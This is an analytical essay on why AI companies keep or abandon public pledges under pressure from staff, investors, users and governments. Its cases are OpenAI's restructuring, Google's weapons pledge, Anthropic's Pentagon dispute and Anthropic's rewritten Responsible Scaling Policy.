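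On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard papers and to stop enforcing existing bans, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees.

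The company kept this concession separate from the compute, probably because giving up a penalty it had never used took no chips away from its products. The terms also threatened the equity of everyone who worked there, since almost all of them would leave one day, whereas only a small group cared strongly about the superalignment team's budget.

### Investors against the nonprofit's control

Investors can also withdraw or refuse to invest, and OpenAI needed their money. On 27 December 2024 it announced a plan to end the structure that limited investors' profits. The plan, as first announced, would have given the nonprofit shares but ended its control of the business. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing a restructuring by the end of 2025.

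SoftBank would not pay unless OpenAI restructured. This condition worked as a threat of exit, but it pushed OpenAI to break its pledge. It was also better designed than most threats by users or staff, because one investor could decide alone, the contract set a date, and OpenAI would know exactly how much money it stood to lose. Microsoft could separately block the restructuring. Under the 2019 agreement, major changes needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

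OpenAI had been loosening the limit on profits for years. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and not "terribly constraining". By January 2023 Microsoft could expect up to $92 billion from its $13 billion investment, and that cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. An employee or donor who objected would have had trouble deciding when to leave, because no single change before the restructuring removed the cap.

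Some former employees did object to the plan. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to be heard in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its founders. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission. They could no longer threaten to leave, but they were now free to describe what OpenAI had told them when they worked there.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more power. Both supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI operates in California while its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so they could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up its assets on poor terms. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, saying it had decided this after talks with both offices and with civic leaders. OpenAI dropped a central part of its announced reversal before it took effect, which is good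 evidence of deterrence. But the attorneys general were threatening legal action, and they were not customers who could leave.

Both offices approved the final structure, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests.

| | Before the restructuring | After October 2025 |
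|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Controlled the for-profit arm | Keeps control and owns about 26% |
| Microsoft | A share of profits up to a limit | Owns about 27%, with no limit |
| If OpenAI declares that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person | The board could cut Microsoft off from later models | An independent panel must make the declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 |

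The investors therefore got most of what they wanted, while the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit also gained money it could count on. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 terms it would have received only $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion paid out. It was also due whatever remained after investors reached their limits. By May 2026, the nonprofit's shares were worth almost $200 billion. Taylor argued that the new structure made the mission safer because it could attract many more investors.

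The nonprofit's formal control of the company may still mean little in practice. All but one of its directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. Nadella told the court that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. More importantly, the attorneys general can insist that the nonprofit's board keep the right to dismiss a chief executive, but they cannot make the staff stay if it uses that right, and the threat of a mass resignation is what defeated the previous directors.

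### Musk's lawsuit

Musk contributed about $38 million to OpenAI in its early years and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that Musk had accepted the need for a for-profit structure and had left because the other founders would not give him control. By the time of the trial, he owned a competing AI company.

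On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine rejected Elon Musk's claims. According to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors found that he had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

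The time limit is a particular problem when a company abandons a pledge gradually. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI relied on limits of three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Microsoft's lawyer asked Nadella whether Musk had contacted him to object after the partnership was announced in 2019, after the exclusive licence of 2020 and after the $10 billion investment of 2023. Nadella said no each time. A donor who sues after the first small change may have little harm to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the change is unmistakable.

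Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer. Fortune (2026) reports that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

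## Military use: Google's weapons pledge and the Pentagon contracts of 2026

Google employees protested and obtained a new pledge on weapons in 2018, five years before OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman. In 2017 Google had begun work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Most of the staff learned of this in early 2018. By April more than 3,000 had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which opened, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." More than 4,000 eventually signed, roughly one employee in twenty, and Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen had resigned.

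### The promise that came out of Project Maven

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, in which the company pledged not to build weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance technologies that violated internationally accepted norms.

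The employees' letter had asked for more, a policy against ever building "warfare technology", while Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The words "principal purpose" also left room for argument. Google had maintained that its Maven software was for non-offensive uses, and someone could say that injuring people is not the principal purpose of a program that finds trucks in a video, even if an officer later uses the result to choose a target.

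The letter contained no threat to resign, and a company of 85,000 people could easily spare a dozen. But Google was competing hard for people who could build machine-learning systems, and its managers could not know how many of the other signatories might also leave. The timing also made it easier for Google to give way, because it could let the contract it had already signed run out.

Giving way also cost Google little money. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. According to emails obtained by journalists, it was worth $15 million, and Google hoped the work would eventually bring in $250 million a year. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $111 billion in 2017.

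In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a larger Pentagon contract, the JEDI cloud project, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It withdrew partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI Principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may have given up a contract it was unlikely to win.

Google's staff changed what Google sold, but they did not stop Project Maven. The Pentagon could buy the same kind of work elsewhere, and other contractors carried on, above all the data company Palantir. By March 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System was suggesting and ranking targets for the American campaign in Iran with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to a Washington Post report summarised by McNamee in Capital Brief.

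### Why Google dropped the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. The list's weapons pledge had lasted six years and eight months, about a year longer than Redis's promise to keep the BSD licence.

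By then the Pentagon was a far more valuable customer. In December 2022 it had chosen Google as one of four companies that could compete for up to $9 billion of cloud work. In June 2025 OpenAI won an AI contract worth up to $200 million, and in July Google, Anthropic and the AI company xAI won contracts with the same ceiling. Google could not have known those terms in February, but it could see which way Pentagon spending was heading. The gain from a reversal, G in the earlier test, had grown.

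Google had also become much less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at two of its offices over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, saying they had disrupted work. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a citizen who protests loses c, and the dismissals raised c for anyone at Google thinking of speaking up.

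After Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, ordinary engineers had more reason to worry about finding another job. The best AI researchers, however, were even harder to replace than in 2018, and Google would have had to take them seriously if enough of them had threatened to leave over weapons. In May 2024, about 200 people at DeepMind, or about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The same share had signed at Google in 2018, but this time Google kept the contracts.

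Threats to leave Google probably became less credible as its rivals opened their models to military use. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began supplying Claude to them through Palantir. An AI researcher who objected to military work could still resign from Google, but most of the other leading developers were now doing it too. Google could also argue that its refusal would protect nobody if the Pentagon bought from the others instead.

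The value of the contracts and the behaviour of rivals seem the most important of these changes. The dismissals of 2024 discouraged protest, but they partly resulted from Google's earlier decision to seek such contracts and defend them. Google also gave no advance notice of the change to its pledge, so employees had no chance to influence the decision.

### Anthropic's two limits

In February 2026, a year after Google dropped its pledge, Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it kept a similar one. The Pentagon had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare"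 and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

These limits were stronger than an ordinary pledge because Anthropic had put them in a contract. But the other party, the Pentagon, now wanted them removed. The people the limits protected, such as Americans whose records the government might search, had no contract with Anthropic, and most were not customers who could leave.

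In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. After months of difficult talks with Anthropic, officials were losing patience. One senior official told Axios that there was a large grey area around what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, because the military may need the software in the middle of an operation.

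The argument for keeping the surveillance limit was that the law did not yet account for AI. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can already collect extensive information about people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. An official may be allowed to look up any one of these records, but human analysts could not read and compare them for the whole population, while a language model might be able to. A contract that permitted every lawful use would therefore permit a kind of surveillance that had previously been impractical and that Congress had never had to consider.

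### The Pentagon leaves

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a national security risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) puts the value of the contract at up to $200 million. Trump wrote that the government "will not do business with them again", though ExecutiveGov notes that the Pentagon and other agencies had six months to phase Claude out.

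The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic break a pledge by threatening to leave. Like SoftBank's condition for investing in OpenAI, the threat was well designed, because the Pentagon demanded a specific change to a contract and Anthropic heard about it in time to comply.

The threat's main weakness was that the Pentagon could not switch models quickly. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Even while threatening to leave, the official who spoke to Axios said that there would have to be "an orderly replacement". According to Scientific American, replacement is slow because technicians have to remove the old model from each system separately, and any new one must pass strict security reviews before it can handle classified work. An expert told the magazine that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon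 took months.

On 17 March, almost three weeks after the ban, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Because the Pentagon still needed those products when it left, Anthropic might reasonably have doubted, by the test for credible threats, that the Pentagon would carry out its threat to leave.

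The label "supply chain risk" let the Pentagon deprive Anthropic of other companies' business as well as its own, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The company replied that he had no such authority, but some defence firms dropped Claude anyway. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon stopped its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, and Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

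### Why Anthropic did not give way

The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic, which was already earning billions of dollars a year from other customers. If the Pentagon had only cancelled it, the refusal would be easy to explain. But officials had been threatening further punishment since mid-February, so Anthropic knew it was risking more than the contract.

Giving way would also have hurt Anthropic. It had recruited people who cared about AI safety, including Jan Leike from OpenAI's superalignment team, and employees who had left one developer over its priorities could leave Anthropic too. Anthropic also sold Claude partly on its reputation for caution. By setting a deadline in a public dispute, the Pentagon made giving way more damaging, because employees and customers would have seen Anthropic give up the limits three days after an ultimatum.

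Amodei and his colleagues may also have believed that the two uses were wrong or too dangerous. Their conduct after February supports this, because they kept the limits after the government had carried out its threats and the possible losses had grown. A company concerned only with money might have sought a settlement by then. But Anthropic was willing to change other pledges. In the same week as its refusal, it loosened its scaling policy, which covers the risks of its most powerful models. Conviction about the two uses and fear of losing staff and reputation together explain the refusal better than either would alone, though it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed.

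Downloads of Claude jumped after the refusal, which suggests that many people approved. Anthropic could not have counted on the increase when it refused, and new subscribers at $20 a month would not quickly replace large corporate contracts.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 26 March and criticised the Pentagon in a 43-page opinion (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). In late August, the California court found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

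The other designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to it. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

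At the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried about the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice by the company and described Hegseth's decision as "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the supply-risk label 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

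On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

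Even a victory might not bring the Pentagon back. The administration has not been united about Anthropic. After comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a senior Pentagon official had to confirm in September that the blacklist still applied (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). But a week later Michael said that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he was not a neutral judge of the replacements.

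The Pentagon now intends to use several models at once. Michael presented this as protection against one developer falling behind its rivals, but it also protects the Pentagon from a developer that insists on limits. In February, Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its terms even though it was difficult to replace. The next developer to refuse a military use will be one of several suppliers and will know what happened to Anthropic.

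### OpenAI signs, then amends

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow. Many people did not believe this. On 2 March, Altman admitted that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would add to the terms, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

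| Subject | What OpenAI announced on 28 February | What it added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Technical safeguards, contract language and existing law would prevent it | An explicit ban on intentional use for surveillance of Americans |
| Personal data bought from companies | No explicit ban | The ban covers buying or using such data |
| The National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | No explicit exclusion | They may not use the service without a new agreement |
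| Autonomous weapons | Cloud-only access, technical safeguards, contract language, existing law and OpenAI staff would prevent them | No announced change |

The sentence about bought data is the most useful addition to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). American agencies can often buy information, such as a phone's location history, that they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect. A promise to obey the law would still allow this, but the new language rules it out, at least on paper.

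Critics doubted that the rest would change much. The new clause, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*, begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and bans only intentional surveillance. An agency that collects Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners could say it never intended to watch the Americans. A court might also read the opening words to mean that the clause allows whatever the law allows. Others thought the additions were a real improvement. Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater", but he ran its main competitor and had just lost the business.

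It is unclear who would enforce the terms. OpenAI planned to involve its own personnel, and the Pentagon would use the model only through the cloud, without holding a copy. OpenAI could therefore notice a violation more easily than Stability AI could once people had downloaded its weights. But to enforce the terms, OpenAI would have to confront a customer that had just made an example of Anthropic.

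It is also puzzling that the Pentagon accepted a ban on domestic surveillance from OpenAI days after expelling Anthropic for insisting on one. OpenAI tied its ban to existing law, so officials may have thought it ruled out nothing they wanted to do. Personal hostility may also have mattered. A source told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance for a public fight. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had told the government Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

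The backlash almost certainly caused the amendment. Altman approached Michael about changing the terms, and Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that the agreement had seemed at risk unless the two sides addressed the surveillance concerns. They had not formally signed the new language when the report appeared on 3 March. Altman announced the change by publishing a memo he had already sent to OpenAI's employees, which suggests that he was worried about his staff as well as his customers.

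OpenAI moved within days and gave up little, as it had in its first retreat over GPT-4o. It kept the contract, and the Pentagon said it had never meant to use ChatGPT for domestic surveillance, so agreeing to say so was easy. People who objected to any work for the military got nothing, but OpenAI did not break a pledge to them in 2026, because it had dropped its ban on military uses two years earlier.

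### How many users left?

The clearest sign of the users' anger came from Sensor Tower, which estimates app downloads and uninstalls. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The usual daily change was about 9%, according to Tech Digest. New downloads fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday.

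At the same time, Claude's downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and over the weekend Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic had wanted to keep the contract with its two limits, and the military was still using Claude in Iran. Lee nevertheless attributes the rise to Anthropic's refusal to work with the Pentagon, and many new users may also have believed that it had refused.

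An increase of 295% means that almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day. The published figures leave out the previous day's number, so the total cannot be calculated from them. If, for example, 30,000 Americans normally deleted ChatGPT in a day, the increase would bring the total to 118,500, which is 88,500 more than usual. That would be about 0.01% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users worldwide.

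The effect on revenue would be smaller still, because most people use ChatGPT for free. If one in twenty of those 88,500 had paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $88,500 a month. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a web browser. OpenAI's earlier Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over one year (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026)), or nearly $17 million a month. Even if the normal number of uninstalls were ten times higher than in the example, the monthly revenue lost from one Saturday's uninstalls would have been only about a twentieth of the contract's monthly value.

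A sustained boycott could have cost far more. About 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month bring in $200 million in a year, as much as the contract. The QuitGPT campaign, which had been urging people to cancel ChatGPT since before the Pentagon agreement, claimed well over a million participants in March. If all of them had cancelled a $20 plan for a year, OpenAI would have lost more than the contract was worth. But that is the campaign's own count, and people can join a boycott online without ever having paid for ChatGPT.

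Other figures suggest that OpenAI's total losses were modest. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily users on mobile alone. It also says that visits to Claude's website had grown 43% in a month and nearly 300% in a year. The yearly rise averages about 12% a month, so visits grew unusually fast that month, but they had been growing quickly long before the dispute. There seems to be no public count of how many people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend later reinstalled it, and without one nobody can say whether the boycott lasted.

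OpenAI did not have those later figures on 2 March either. It had seen two days of sharply rising uninstalls and a competitor at the top of the app store, and could not know whether the trend would continue. An early surge can therefore raise a developer's estimate of p, the probability that many people will leave, even if most users eventually stay.

### The letter from two companies' staff

Employees also protested. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter about the dispute, according to Townhall. On 13 March, employees of both companies filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

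When Google left Project Maven after its staff protested in 2018, the Pentagon found other suppliers. A protest across two competitors could in theory prevent that. If the staff of all the leading developers refused the same uses together, the Pentagon could not get the best models for those uses from anyone else, and no developer would need to fear losing the work to a less scrupulous rival.

Too few employees of OpenAI and Google signed. They numbered about an eighth of those who had signed at Google alone in 2018, and fell far short of the 97% of OpenAI's staff who had threatened to resign in 2023. xAI was also ready to supply the Pentagon, so soldiers could use Grok whatever employees at the other two companies decided.

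## Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its safety policy, which it had made in 2023: to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Most of the people this promise protected didn't work for Anthropic, subscribe to its products or own its shares, so they had no labour, business or investment to withdraw in response.

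### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build models that it could not yet make safe. Scaling meant making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. The policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

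Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, because the model could provide some dangerous information but not reliably enough to help much more than a search engine. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic would need security that criminal groups were unlikely to defeat before it trained such a model, and could release the model only if expert testers tried hard to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

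Anthropic would test a model whenever the effective computing power behind it had quadrupled, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the warning should come at about 10. A model that narrowly passed at 9 units would face another test at 36, well short of 60.

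If a test showed a warning sign and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the risk. If the risk was real, training would resume only once the company had defined the next safety level and put that level's protections in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, staff would lock down access to its weights and executives would consider deleting them.

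Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to customers during one. This made its promise to pause more believable, since a company that would go bankrupt in a pause is unlikely to start one. But Anthropic put up nothing that an outsider could collect if it broke the promise.

### Its power to change the policy

Anthropic kept the right to amend the policy. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental. It could imagine loosening the policy substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it added that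 it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the second version of its policy let the company consider lowering its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the American government for regulation.

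Anthropic loosened other requirements in small steps. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that users who tricked a model into helping them were a more likely danger than employees who stole one. Each change had a plausible reason, and none was an obvious occasion for a mass resignation. Schelling saw this difficulty in threatening one large punishment for many small retreats.

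### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains a general promise to pause. The main reason Anthropic gave was that if it paused while other developers continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
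|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay required only in certain competitive situations |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A reason not to promise the strongest safeguards alone |
| Safeguards for future models | Fixed requirements for each level, written in advance | Recommendations for the industry, plus Anthropic's own goals |
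| Reports | Test results published where possible | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside review of risk reports | No such reports | Required only for very capable models with heavily redacted reports |
| Changing the policy | Board approval after consulting the Trust | The same |

Anthropic kept its existing protections but dropped its promise to add much stronger ones before going further. For example, security good enough to resist theft by most governments became a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

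In their place, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". The company promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had met two of the goals. These were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to finish an internal report, so neither was an especially hard test.

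The risk reports cover models that Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells. In them, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clearly no competitor is close behind. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It also promises to try seriously to copy any better safeguard that a rival has adopted without undue burden, though not necessarily to delay while doing so.

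Suppose instead that three companies are about to build such a model and one of them is careless. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and its competitors are not all safe, so neither promise to delay applies. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop in that situation if its own safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. It also gave the Trust power to order an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, adjusted the definition of a model that automates AI research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other bottlenecks kept overall progress steady. The remaining promises to delay and the automatic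 outside review both depend on this definition.

### Did the policy bind Anthropic?

Many people had taken the promise to pause as firm. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, write that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. Some critics say Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that people had made career decisions because of it.

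The fullest defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says he always saw the policy as a first attempt that would change. He hoped it would push companies to build safeguards and give legislators something to copy, and he never counted on a voluntary pause. As for the careers, he has replied to critics that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who relied on it.

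The 2023 text supports the critics on what Anthropic promised. It made the pause depend on the company's own safeguards, and its main provisions did not make the pause depend on regulation or on rivals doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause perhaps their most notable aspect. As late as March 2025, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

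According to Karnofsky, the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly describes the 2024 version. The 2023 version had only the emergency clause, which concerned something close to a war. METR had proposed a broader exception that year, but Anthropic left it out of its first policy.

He is right that the company could revise the policy. The policy had included a procedure for revision from the start, and Anthropic followed it, so its 2023 promise was to pause unless the board changed the policy first. Anthropic did not use either exception. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, with careful developers pausing while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". Under METR's proposal, a company that used the exception would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was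 no longer safe. By amending the policy early, Anthropic avoided having to make that admission.

Karnofsky's reasons for changing the promise deserve more weight than his account of its history. The next safety levels would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from government-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the protections ready by then without a pause, possibly one lasting years. He thinks some companies close behind would have treated that pause as an opportunity. He also doubts it would have alarmed governments into acting, because the evidence was too unclear.

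However, a developer that drops its limits to keep up with less careful rivals becomes more like them. Anthropic's argument works only if its presence at the frontier does more good than its restraint would. Karnofsky measures neither, and he works for a company that would lose a great deal by pausing. Williams and Freund, who do not work for such a company, were initially quite negative about the change but came to think that an honest withdrawal was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will copy the withdrawal but not the new reports.

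The timing fits the earlier account of pledges that stop being binding as the gain from breaking them grows. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating research. Reaching that threshold would have required a detailed case that the risks were under control. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Karnofsky says that design flaws prompted the rewrite, not a sudden rise in danger, but the main flaw he describes is that the policy might soon have forced a pause.

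The promise had some effect while it lasted. Karnofsky believes that without it Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, which required many busy teams to cooperate. He thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone at the company knew that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it, so staff resisted anything that endangered it and could raise the problem with senior colleagues. On his account, people inside Anthropic enforced the policy without anyone having to threaten to leave.

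### Who could have left

Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so the public had no chance to object beforehand. Some employees did have a chance, because Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year and staff had discussed whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old commitments. Losing those employees would also have hurt Anthropic the most. If several hundred researchers had threatened to resign unless the promise stayed, the company would have had to listen.

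In 2023, OpenAI's staff could fall back on a job offer from Microsoft, but Anthropic's staff would have found it hard to say where they would go. A researcher who left Anthropic over the pause could join another leading developer, but Karnofsky did not believe that any of them would pause alone for long. The researcher could move to a university or nonprofit with a clearer conscience, but for much less money and with little chance to work on the most advanced models. Someone who still thought Anthropic was the most careful of the leading developers would have considered these options worse than staying, so their threat to leave would have been a bluff.

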